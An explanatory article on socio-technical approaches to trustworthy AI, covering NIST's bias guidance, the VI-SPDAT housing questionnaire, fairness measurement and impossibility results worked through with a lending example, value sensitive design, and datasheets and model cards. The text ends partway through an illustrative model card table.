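# Socio-technical approaches to trustworthy AI: documentation, data, testing, participation and human oversight

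## What is a socio-technical approach to trustworthy AI?

A socio-technical approach to artificial intelligence (AI) treats an AI system as a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that shape how it is built and used. Governments and standards bodies use the term "trustworthy AI" for systems with certain properties, such as safety, privacy and fairness. Advocates of the socio-technical approach argue that examining software alone cannot establish these properties, because the same software can be harmless in one setting and damaging in another. The idea entered official American guidance in March 2022, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, published *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022). The paper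 argues that documentation, suitable datasets, testing, participation and human oversight all help, but that none of them is enough.

### A housing questionnaire

One of their examples comes from American homelessness services, which never have enough housing for everyone who needs it. In 2012 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development began requiring the local bodies it funds to centralise intake, but didn't tell them which tool to use. Moses and Oliva (2022) recount in *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* that two organisations, OrgCode Consulting and Community Solutions, released a free questionnaire in 2013 called the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool, or VI-SPDAT. An interviewer asks about housing history, health and safety on the streets, and the answers add up to a score. In one version, scores run from 0 to 17. People who score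 3 or less qualify for no housing help, those in the middle for temporary help, and those who score 9 or more for permanent supportive housing. By 2015 communities in at least 39 states used some form of the tool.

OrgCode says it designed the questionnaire for triage, a quick first sort. Staff were then supposed to assess the household properly, using observation, records and what other professionals knew about it. Many communities skipped that step and treated the score as the decision. Schwartz and colleagues classify the case as deployment bias, their term for the use of a model in ways its developers did not intend.

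Misuse was only part of the problem with the VI-SPDAT, because the tool's own accuracy is in doubt. The evaluations that Moses and Oliva collected had mixed results. Researchers found that scores on the youth version did predict who would return to homelessness, but a study of individual adults found the opposite. At least three studies found racial disparities in the results. OrgCode concedes that it did not design the questionnaire with racial or gender equity in mind, and says its advisers warned that using race or gender as criteria would break fair-housing law. Nobody can cleanly separate the harm caused by the questions from the harm caused by cities relying on the total score.

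The cities also had reasons to use the questionnaire. They faced a federal requirement, and the questionnaire was free. Before it, caseworkers used their own discretion, and Moses and Oliva note that a person's chance of housing could depend on which caseworker they got. When OrgCode proposed to retire the tool in December 2020, many local systems had built it into their procedures. In *The Time Seems Right*, OrgCode therefore advised them to keep using it for another year or two, in case stopping sooner made the whole system break down.

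A field test in online advertising is a better example of a system that worked as intended and still produced a bad result. Schwartz and colleagues describe an advertisement for careers in science and engineering, part of an effort to interest more women in those fields. The algorithm that placed it kept costs down, as its designers intended. But women make more household purchases than men, so advertisers pay more to reach them. Showing the advertisement to men was therefore cheaper, and over 20% more men than women saw it. Reading the code would not have revealed the cause, because the code minimised cost without referring to gender, and the disparity came from the higher price of advertising to women.

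### Origin of the term

The practice of treating machinery and workers as one system began in British coal mines. Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, recalls its origins in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981). In 1949, output in the newly nationalised coal industry had not kept pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%. The Institute was then training a former miner, Ken Bamforth, who revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported an unusual arrangement in a new seam, the Haighmoor.

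Most of the pit worked by the "longwall" method. Mechanisation had enlarged the operation, managers had split the work into one-man, one-task jobs, and supervisors coordinated them, often coercively. In the Haighmoor seam, better control of the roof had allowed a shorter coal face. The men there worked in small groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely ran themselves, as miners had done before mechanisation. Absenteeism was low, accidents were rare and productivity was high. *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (Trist and Bamforth, 1951) examined the psychological situation of a work group under the mechanised method, in relation to both the social structure and the technology of the work.

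From this case, Trist drew the general lesson that economic performance and job satisfaction both depend on how well the people and the equipment fit each other, so a designer has to work on both. Engineers had been designing whatever organisation the equipment seemed to need, and managers then tried to make up for the harm to workers with better pay or "human relations". The Haighmoor seam did show that the same kind of machinery can be used in workplaces organised in different ways. But it is only suggestive evidence for Trist's general claim, because the seam differed from the rest of the pit in its physical conditions as well as its organisation, and the observers were excited by what they saw.

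The term "socio-technical" has since broadened. Trist reports that his colleague Fred Emery wanted as early as 1959 to reserve it for "operative" institutions, whose output depends directly on their equipment, and to exclude "regulative" ones, which deal in norms, power and social structure. A court that consults a computer-generated risk score would arguably not qualify under that definition, yet courts are now among the standard examples. Trist himself extended the term to mass media and buildings. More recently, *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) applies it to generative AI, on the view that models, people and institutions continually shape one another's values. Used this broadly, the term excludes very little. Broad uses also tend to omit Trist's practical demand that somebody redesign the organisation along with the machine, which a developer does not meet by adding a paragraph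 on social context to a technical report.

### Five abstraction traps

In 2019, the term entered the debate about fair algorithms in a sense closer to its original one. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) addressed computer scientists who were trying to build fairness into machine-learning models. Programmers learn early to use abstraction, which means describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it. Selbst and colleagues think this habit misleads researchers who work on fairness. They see fairness as a property of a hiring process or a criminal court, so they consider it a category error to look for it in the model alone.

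Their running example is the score that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date if released before trial. Suppose the developer guarantees that, at given thresholds for low, medium and high risk, racial disparity in treatment will stay below some figure. The guarantee assumes that judges follow the score. If a judge follows it only some of the time, the effective thresholds shift and the promised figure may no longer hold; if she departs from it more often for one group than for another, the guarantee may be worthless. Selbst and colleagues name five ways of going wrong:

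- In the framing trap, designers model only part of the system over which fairness is supposed to hold, such as the score without the judge.
- In the portability trap, they move a tool made for one social setting into another where it may mislead or do harm.
- In the formalism trap, they expect mathematics to settle the meaning of a concept like fairness, which depends on procedure and context and which people legitimately dispute.
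- In the ripple effect trap, they overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people already there, as when judges give more weight to the risk of reoffending because it now comes with a number.
- In the solutionism trap, they never ask whether the best answer might involve no technology.

The housing questionnaire closely fits the second of these. OrgCode says it first developed the VI-SPDAT for the registry weeks of a national housing campaign and did not foresee its role in community-wide intake.

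Selbst and colleagues accept that no designer can model a whole court system, let alone a society, and that including everything would throw away the benefits of abstraction. They ask only that designers draw the boundary around at least one social element as well as the technical one, and tell people where the boundary lies when making a claim about fairness.

### NIST's account of bias

Schwartz and colleagues took up the same line of argument for a government audience in NIST Special Publication 1270. The document offers voluntary guidance on one threat to trustworthiness, bias. Schwartz and colleagues drew on a literature review, a workshop, conversations with experts and public comments, but did not test the practices they recommend.

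Schwartz and colleagues sort bias into three categories. Systemic bias comes from institutions whose procedures favour some groups and disadvantage others. It can arise without anyone being prejudiced, when the majority follows existing rules. Statistical and computational bias comes from data that do not represent the population, or from a model too simple for what it describes, so that errors lean in one direction instead of cancelling out as random errors would. Human bias comes from the mental shortcuts people use to reach a judgement or fill in missing information, including when they read a machine's output. Schwartz and colleagues warn that being aware of a human bias does not mean a person can control it.

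The categories affect one another. People who speak English as a second language are less likely to use voice assistants. If a company then trains its next assistant on recordings from its most frequent users, the recordings will include less speech from this group, and the product will probably continue to serve them badly. A statistician could detect the gap in the recordings, but somebody still has to notice who is missing and care about it.

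To show where bias gets in, Schwartz and colleagues adapted a four-stage lifecycle from earlier models:

1. In pre-design, an organisation frames the problem, picks out possible data and decides whether it needs AI at all. Who holds the power to make those choices matters as much as the choices.
2. In design and development, a team analyses requirements, selects or builds a model, trains it, and checks before release that bias stays within limits set in advance.
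3. In deployment, people start to use the system, and the organisation has to monitor it, retrain it or, if need be, withdraw it.
4. Test and evaluation runs alongside the other three, and what the testers find goes back into pre-design.

The last of these runs continuously, so "stage" is a slightly odd word for it. Testing before launch cannot replace testing afterwards, because the context of use (the users, tasks, organisation and social setting) may have changed.

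Schwartz and colleagues group the difficulties into three areas: datasets; test, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV); and human factors. The dataset questions concern who is included in the data and who is left out. The TEVV questions concern how to know what a right answer would be. Human factors cover who makes decisions and how, both among the people who build a system and among the professionals who receive its output.

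Schwartz and colleagues offer remedies for all three, but caution that "none of these practices individually or in concert are a panacea against bias". They think even a team that documented its system, balanced its data, tested it, consulted the public and put a person in charge of the output could still do harm, because current remedies lack guidance that connects them to the values of the society in which the system operates. They admit that the methods for measuring such social factors are still at an early stage, and leave that work to others.

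### The ACLU's objection

An earlier draft, which NIST published for comment in June 2021, said much less about society. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2021) replied that the approach was "overly tech-determinist", meaning that NIST had looked for the sources of mistrust mainly inside the technology. The ACLU said the draft overlooked factors such as the social setting of AI systems, the law around them, market incentives that reward untrustworthy products, and the exclusion of affected people from decisions about whether to adopt a system.

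The last of these rests on the distinction between a tool's users and the people it affects, which engineers easily miss. For example, welfare workers use a tool for screening reports of child maltreatment, but a family that might lose a child may view it very differently. The ACLU wanted NIST to name such affected people as stakeholders at every stage. It also disliked the phrase "cultivating" public trust, which seemed to treat mistrust as the public's problem. It objected to a passage about deploying automation in "trusted institutions" as well, citing a 2021 Gallup poll in which only 20% of Americans expressed much confidence in the criminal justice system.

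NIST described the main change in the final version as a new emphasis on the societal context in which people use AI, with much more attention to human and systemic bias. Schwartz and colleagues added a section on discrimination law in response to comments. They also warned against techno-solutionism, the belief that the right code can solve any problem. Cynthia Khoo of Georgetown Law's privacy centre and other experts had urged them to give this warning, according to FedScoop's *NIST takes socio-technical approach to AI bias en route to management standard*. Schwartz and colleagues also strongly recommended consulting the communities a system might affect before anyone decides to build it.

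The commenters changed NIST's diagnosis of the problem more than its criteria for trustworthy AI. The final text still uses the phrase "trusted institutions", with criminal justice as one of the examples. The draft's "technical characteristics" of trustworthy AI became "technical and socio-technical characteristics", but the list is the same apart from two words added to the item on bias. Khoo was content with the document as a framework and told FedScoop that the real test would be whether it prevents harmful or discriminatory systems.

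### What counts as trustworthy

That list matters because its trustworthiness characteristics are the first step in turning general values into things an organisation can be asked to show. NIST drew it up while still preparing its broader AI Risk Management Framework. The best-known European counterpart comes from the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which in 2019 turned four ethical principles (autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) into seven requirements. The wording below follows the summary in ELLIS Alicante's *A Sociotechnical Approach to Trustworthy AI*.

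| Concern | NIST, March 2022 | EU expert group, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Working properly and safely | Accuracy; reliability; robustness; safety; security and resilience | Technical robustness and safety |
| Personal data | Privacy | Privacy and data governance |
| Intelligibility | Explainability and interpretability | Transparency |
| Equal treatment | Harmful biases mitigated or controlled | Diversity and non-discrimination |
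| Human control | No separate item | Human oversight |
| Answerability | No separate item | Accountability |
| Wider effects | No separate item | Societal and environmental well-being |

NIST divides technical performance into several items, while the European group covers it in a single requirement and has three others for matters that NIST's list leaves out. An engineer could hope to measure most of the NIST items on the product itself, but oversight and accountability exist only in the organisation that runs it. The gap is smaller than it looks in the table, because Schwartz and colleagues discuss both oversight and accountability at length, though as things to do rather than as properties that a trustworthy system must have.

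The row on intelligibility also leaves out a disagreement. The ACLU's comments distinguished two kinds of transparency: explaining a system to the people who use it or are subject to its judgments, and opening it to the public so that outsiders can keep checking it for discrimination. NIST's "explainability and interpretability" covers the first kind, but the ACLU thought the draft had not sufficiently addressed the second.

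### The practices and the values behind them

Documentation records what a system is for and how its makers built it. A datasheet describes how a dataset was created, what it contains and which uses it suits. A model card briefly describes a model's intended use, performance and limits. A system card is a developer's long report on the testing, risks and safeguards of a general-purpose model it has released. All three are supposed to support transparency, and also accountability, since others can hold a developer to its written claims.

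Work on datasets means finding data that suit the purpose, checking whom they represent, and correcting imbalances where possible. This work mainly serves fairness, but accuracy for less-represented groups also depends on it.

TEVV checks whether a system meets its specification and serves its purpose. It is meant to ensure that the system is safe and reliable, and that it "does what is claimed", which Schwartz and colleagues count as part of trustworthiness. When testing for fairness, testers can choose among many competing mathematical definitions.

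Participation, or participatory design, gives users or affected people a part in decisions about a system. It supports their autonomy, and it promotes fairness on the reasoning that people notice harms to themselves that designers overlook. The ACLU also sees it as a matter of democracy, because a public agency that adopts an algorithm adopts the policies built into it.

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person reviews, approves or overrides a system's output. This is meant to improve safety, as a last check on error, and to provide the human oversight that the European group requires.

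Impact assessments and audits both serve accountability by helping an organisation monitor its other practices. An impact assessment is a structured examination, normally before deployment, of whom a system could harm and how. An audit checks a system or an organisation against stated criteria, and either insiders or outsiders may carry it out.

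## How does a value become something that can be checked?

A bank cannot test a loan-scoring model for fairness until someone decides what fairness means for its loans. Value sensitive design is a method for making such decisions early and deliberately. Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed it since the 1980s, in research on how people use computers. Friedman and her co-author Hendry define values as "what is important to people in their lives", with a focus on ethics, according to Van de Poel's survey *Design for values* (2024).

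Designers who use the method first work out who has a stake in the system, including people who never use it but are affected by it, such as a shopkeeper whose customers can't get credit. The designers then ask these people what matters to them, through interviews, sketches and scenarios.

Designers can't simply accept what stakeholders say they value. Van de Poel points out that some people think it important to treat those of another race differently, but that this doesn't make discrimination a moral value. Designers therefore have to ask what reasons support a stakeholder's wish. He also argues that designers and their clients shouldn't substitute their own values, and that the parties should deliberate together instead.

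### The values hierarchy

*Translating Values into Design Requirements* (van de Poel, 2013) proposed a three-level "values hierarchy" for turning a value into a specification. A value is a general statement of what is worth pursuing, a norm is what pursuing it requires in a particular setting, and a design requirement specifies what engineers should build. The table applies the hierarchy to a bank's loan model. It adds a row for the conception of the value, meaning how it is defined, and one for the measure that would show whether the bank has met the requirement.

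| Level | One defensible choice | Another defensible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Fairness | Fairness |
| Conception | Similar applicants get similar treatment | Different groups fare comparably |
| Norm | Never base a decision on race or sex | Avoid policies that burden one group without a business reason |
| Design requirement | The model receives no data on race or sex | Applicants who would repay face a similar risk of refusal in every group |
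| Measure | A list of the model's inputs | The gap between groups in refusals of people who would repay |

Nobody can derive either column from the word "fairness". *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from the European farm-technology project IoF2020, describes the move from one layer to the next as translation rather than deduction. Van de Poel gives the example of privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, users need a screen where they can choose who sees what and later change those choices. If it means that information should go only where people find it appropriate, programmers would have to build in rules, such as letting a doctor but not an employer see a diagnosis.

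In lending, the two columns can conflict. A model with no data on race may still refuse one group far more often, because an address can stand in for race. To detect this, the bank needs to know its applicants' race, which the model must not have under the left-hand column. The bank could satisfy both columns by giving the data only to its auditors. But if the auditors found a gap in refusal rates, the engineers might have to take race into account to close it, which the left-hand norm forbids.

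Van de Poel lists four things stakeholders may disagree about: whether a value is relevant, how much it matters against other values, how to define it, and how to specify it in a given case. A bank's directors and a civil-rights group could both accept that fairness matters more than speed, yet still choose different columns. The hierarchy shows where they disagree, though it doesn't settle the dispute. It also works from the bottom up, since anyone who finds an odd requirement in an existing system can ask what it is for, and keep asking until they reach a value.

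American law has recently moved from one norm in the table towards the other. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, implemented by a rule called Regulation B, bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and other traits. From 1977 Regulation B included an "effects test", or disparate impact test, according to the National Consumer Law Center's critical account, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*. Under that test, a lending policy broke the rule if it had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in April 2026, effective 21 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

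The CFPB holds that the Act never covered disparate impact, and its new rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, describes the change as clarifying what the statute requires. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community developers sued in October. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for the NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs. A bank's statisticians could compare refusals by group before and after July and get the same figure both times, but only the old version of Regulation B made that figure potential evidence of a violation in its own right.

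### Measuring what nobody can observe

Suppose the bank does want to compare applicants who would repay. It can't directly observe whether an applicant would. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) approach this problem with tools from the social sciences, where researchers have long tried to measure things like intelligence and political ideology. Such things are called constructs, abstractions that people can only infer from something observable. To operationalise a construct, a researcher picks a proxy and makes assumptions about how the proxy relates to the construct and what errors arise. Jacobs and Wallach call the result a measurement model.

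The crudest model of a person's social and economic position equates it with income and assumes that the income figure is exact. This model would rank an artist with a large inheritance and few sales too low. The income figure can also be wrong. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system added up the wages a claimant received in a one-month window that started when they applied. Someone who was paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and so lose benefits. The error came from assuming that one window contains one month's pay, even though the wages were added correctly.

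A loan model needs similar assumptions. Its designers must decide whether a borrower "defaults" after one missed payment, after three, or only when the bank writes off the debt. They must also guess whether the people the bank turned down would have repaid.

Jacobs and Wallach want designers to test these assumptions before anyone relies on the results. One test is for reliability, which means that the measurement shouldn't change if the construct hasn't. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that estimated teachers' effectiveness from their pupils' test results. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

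Construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure, is harder to establish. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, and the examples below come from their paper.

| Aspect of validity | Question to ask | Example of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A teacher's score jumps from 6 to 96 |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Arrests stand in for crimes, but some arrests are mistaken and many crimes lead to none |
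| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the concept? | A teacher with excellent reviews gets a low score |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other concept? | The cost of a patient's care reflects access to doctors as well as need |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that the model left out? | Patients with the same expected costs differ in health by race |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already believe about the concept? | Students from rich families have low incomes but good health |
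| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Teachers "teach to the test" |

None of these gives a simple pass or fail, and a designer can misread them. Agreement with other measures is reassuring only if those measures are sound. Two tools that both treat arrests as crimes, for example, will tend to agree. A critic could also dispute the last row, arguing that bad consequences are a reason not to use a measure but don't make it inaccurate. Jacobs and Wallach follow the psychologist Samuel Messick, who thought a measure's consequences and accuracy were inseparable because measurements shape how people understand the thing measured. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework to language models that grade other models' answers.

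Fairness is an unusually difficult construct. Jacobs and Wallach call it "essentially contested", meaning that people hold different and sometimes incompatible ideas of it. They think computer scientists favour measures that compare groups because these are numerical and need no information from outside the system. Such measures leave out much of what philosophers and lawyers mean by fairness, including any duty to repair past injustice. For example, some lenders run special credit programmes for groups that have historically lacked credit, and comparing error rates cannot show whether those programmes are fair.

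### When two measures of fairness conflict

A bank that has decided to compare groups must still choose which comparison to make. For example, it might have 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. If given loans, 50% of group A and 20% of group B would default. These shares are the base rates. The bank refuses everyone its model flags as a likely defaulter.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
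| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Defaulters the bank refuses | 400 | 160 |
| Repayers the bank refuses | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% |
| Recall | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

Precision is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. Recall is the share of defaulters that the model identifies. Both are equal across the groups, so the bank can say that a refusal is equally likely to be correct in each group. But the false positive rate, the share of reliable borrowers whom the bank refuses, is four times as high in group A, which gives reliable borrowers in that group a clear reason to complain.

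The bank can't remove the gap by trying harder to be even-handed. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that a single equation connects the quantities:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Here FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is precision and TPR (true positive rate) is recall. The formula comes from counting flags in a group of N people. The model correctly flags TPR × p × N of them, and for each correct flag it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. At 80% precision, that is one wrong flag for every four right ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people who would repay gives the false positive rate. For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. If precision and recall are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, the false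 positive rates must also differ.

The bank could make the false positive rates match, but it would have to give up something else. It could reverse three quarters of its refusals in group A at random. The false positive rate there would drop to 5% and precision would stay at 80%, but recall would fall to 20%, and the bank would lend to 400 people who default instead of 100. Or it could refuse another 120 good borrowers in group B. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 20%, but half the people refused in group B would have repaid, and no one in group A would be better off.

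Chouldechova examined a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, COMPAS's maker, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova found that both claims were right. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score whose high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups was bound to have unequal error rates.

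Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about three conditions for scores that express a probability. The first is that scores should match actual default rates in each group, so that, for example, about 30% of the people who score 30% default. The second is that the average score of defaulters should be the same in both groups, and the third is that the average score of people who repay should be too. No method can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. Even with equal base rates, a model that meets them may not be useful, since a bank could do so by giving everyone the same score. The theorem also applies to a loan officer who estimates risks, so replacing the software with a person doesn't avoid it.

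According to Jacobs and Wallach, both sides of the COMPAS dispute were defending values. Equal precision reflects the view that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, and equal error rates reflect the view that no group should suffer more than its share of mistakes. Mathematics can show that the two conflict, but it cannot settle which is more important. The equation also takes the base rates as given, although they depend on the proxy. COMPAS counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, so if police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing. In lending, a group that pays higher interest may default more often because its loans are harder to repay.

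### How much does approximate fairness solve?

Few organisations need exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) let false positive rates, false negative rates (the share of defaulters the model misses) and precision each differ between groups by up to five points. They find many combinations that satisfy all three limits, as long as the groups' base rates are less than 20 points apart. Base rate differences of 10 to 15 points are common, they say, so the impossibility theorem may rule out less in practice than it seems.

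They also searched five real datasets, covering 16 prediction tasks, for groups of people that a fair model could select. In loan data from Taiwan, about 21% of women and 24% of men were in the class the model had to predict, and a fair selection existed for any share of customers the model had to pick. In data from a Ukrainian school exam in German, the rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban pupils, and they found no fair selection.

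These results show that fair selections exist, but not that a bank could find them. Bell and colleagues searched with the outcomes already known, whereas a lender has to decide before it knows who will repay. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) comes closer to a usable tool. Its method adjusts a model's outputs after training to keep violations of three competing fairness criteria small. In the paper's experiments, the method improved all three at once with little loss of performance.

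Allowing a five-point tolerance doesn't solve the bank's problem in the worked example, where the base rates are 30 points apart. Suppose the bank uses the full five points in group A's favor, with precision of 82.5% in A and 77.5% in B, and recall of 77.5% in A and 82.5% in B. The false positive rates are still about 16% in A and 6% in B. If a much more accurate model raised precision to 95% in A and 90% in B, with recall at 80% in both, the rates would fall to about 4% and 2%. This agrees with a second theorem from Kleinberg and colleagues, that approximate fairness requires either nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Bell and colleagues have mainly shown that these conditions can be looser than many researchers assumed.

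Another reply is that most uses don't require every criterion at once. If a school uses a model to offer tutoring, the serious mistake is to miss a pupil who needs it, so the school should compare the rates at which the model makes that mistake. If a high score leads to a prison sentence or a refused loan, people are hurt when the model flags them wrongly. This advice works well where one kind of error plainly matters most. It helps less in lending, because a loan to somebody who can't repay it may hurt the borrower as well as the bank.

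### From principles to practice

A well-known criticism of AI ethics concerns the gap between a principle such as "be fair" and a measure such as a false positive rate. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the University of Oxford, argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that widespread agreement on principles may hide disagreement about what they mean. The principles resemble those of medical ethics, but doctors also share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a duty of care. Their profession has a long history of working out what good conduct is, and tested ways of applying its principles. Courts and professional bodies can punish doctors who fall short. Mittelstadt thought AI development lacked all of these. A data scientist at a bank, for instance, works for the bank and has no comparable duty to the applicant.

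People who build assessment methods accept much of this criticism and try to supply what is missing. The European Commission's expert group published a checklist that organisations can use to assess their own systems, and another group designed a rating modelled on energy-efficiency labels. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, think that a checklist alone is too rigid. They break each value into criteria, and each criterion into signs that an assessor can look for, which may be numbers, working practices or cues that a user can see in the product. Their framework arranges the values in a circle, with values that share a motive side by side and competing ones apart. Yurrita and colleagues want a wide range of stakeholders, not only engineers, to negotiate when criteria exclude each other.

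These methods work better for some values than others. In *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI*, Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) reviewed 183 publications and found that technical requirements such as accuracy have established metrics and test procedures. Human-centred requirements often need judgements about ethics, law and culture. An organisation that checks only what it can easily measure will therefore tend to neglect the human-centred requirements.

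There is also little evidence that the methods achieve their purpose. Van de Poel, who is sympathetic to them, knows of few good cases in which designers addressed several values from start to finish and someone then systematically evaluated the outcome. He adds that there are currently no good ways to confirm that a finished design embodies the intended values. Method developers have therefore answered only part of Mittelstadt's criticism. The methods they have produced are not yet proven, and a better method would not give the data scientist a duty to the applicant or give the applicant a way to hold the data scientist to account.

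### Who should settle the trade-offs?

The bank could most easily leave the choice between precision and error rates to its experts, who understand the options and can decide quickly. They might use cost-benefit analysis, which puts all the values on one scale, but they would then need to say how many wrongly refused borrowers are as bad as one default. The bank's accounts can show what a default costs, but not how much a wrong refusal harms the person refused. Van de Poel describes alternatives, such as setting a minimum for each value, which somebody still has to choose, or looking for a new design that avoids the conflict. Jacobs and Wallach object that experts who make such choices in mathematical language hide them from the people most likely to be affected.

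Affected people know things the experts don't, including which mistakes do the most damage. In value sensitive design, a feature that some stakeholders strongly oppose is called a "value dam", and designers should normally avoid it. Stakeholders may also agree on a requirement for different reasons. A civil-rights group might accept a five-point limit on the gap in false positive rates as a matter of justice, and a bank might accept it to avoid lawsuits. But affected people don't all want the same thing. If the error rates were matched by refusing 120 more good borrowers, all 120 would come from group B. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may simply reflect who had the most power, at the expense of marginalised people and future generations, who have little or no voice.

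A bank can't ignore the law, and a refused applicant can sometimes enforce it. But the law can change. A regulator removed the effects test after almost 50 years. States including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict rules of their own, and any litigation could take years, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. In the meantime, a national lender may need one definition of fairness for Massachusetts and another for places that follow only the federal rule.

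Elected bodies have the best claim to choose between values on behalf of everyone, including people who would never attend a consultation, but they tend to state those values imprecisely. Congress banned discrimination in lending in general terms, and more than half a century later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and its critics disagree about whether the ban covers unequal effects or only different treatment. Officials decide such questions, and they don't have to change course after asking the public for comments. The bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal and then made only clarifying edits, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reports in *CFPB Finalizes Regulation B Subpart A Rule Largely as Proposed* (2026). Supporters of the new rule can reasonably answer that an elected president had ordered agencies to drop disparate impact, the test based on effects,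 and that voters are entitled to change policy. But leaving the question to a majority is dangerous for a minority that the old test protected, because the majority can remove that protection.

The values hierarchy suggests dividing the work among several groups. Legislators are best placed to choose the norm, and affected people can help decide which errors matter most. Experts can then calculate the trade-offs of each option, and courts can enforce the result. The weakness of this division is that every handover involves another translation. An engineer who sets the tolerance at ten points instead of five may undo much of what the legislators intended without breaking any of their instructions. Others can notice and object only if the engineer has recorded the figure and the reason for it.

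## What does documentation reveal, and what does it leave out?

An engineer who records a tolerance and the reason for it needs to put them where other people will look. Two papers, both co-written by Timnit Gebru, proposed standard forms for this purpose. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) presents a form for datasets, and *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) presents one for trained models.

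### Datasheets

Gebru and colleagues took the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply a datasheet with every component, however simple, so that buyers know how it behaves and what it is suitable for. Their version has seven groups of questions, which cover a dataset's life from conception to maintenance.

| Group | What the dataset's creator explains |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset, for whom, and who paid |
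| Composition | What each record represents, whether the records are a representative sample, which groups of people they identify, and any known errors or gaps |
| Collection | How and when they got the data, what they paid the collectors, and whether the people described knew, consented and can withdraw |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What they changed or removed, and whether they kept the raw data |
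| Uses | What people have done with the dataset, what else it could suit, and what nobody should use it for |
| Distribution | Who can have it, and under what licence or restrictions |
| Maintenance | Who looks after it, and how users will hear about corrections |

Creators should read all the questions before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the process because answering the questions is meant to make people think. They tested early drafts with product teams at two large American technology companies and found that the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so they moved those questions into the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead, so readers have to draw the legal conclusion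 themselves.

A datasheet can expose a dataset's lack of construct validity. For example, if the creator of a crime dataset writes that the labels come from arrest records, a reader can see that the dataset measures policing as well as crime. But Gebru and colleagues don't offer a datasheet as proof of construct validity or of what a dataset contains.

### Model cards

A model card is one or two pages long and has nine sections. The example below is for an imaginary model that helps emergency department nurses decide whom to examine first. All the figures are made up.

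| Section | What it is for | Entry for the triage model |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Maker, date, version, type, contact | Version 2.1, March 2026; decision-tree model; address for reporting errors |
| Intended use | Purposes, users and uses to avoid | Helps triage nurses to rank adults on arrival. Not for children, and not for sending anyone home |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect performance | Age, sex and first language. Tested for age and sex only, because hospitals seldom record language |
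| Metrics | Measures and thresholds, with reasons | Recall: the share of patients admitted to intensive care within 24 hours whom the model had flagged. Chosen because a missed patient may die |
| Evaluation data | What the developer tested on, and why | 20,000 visits to two city hospitals; 1,000 of these patients went to intensive care |
| Training data | The same for training, where possible | 300,000 visits to five city hospitals; records confidential |
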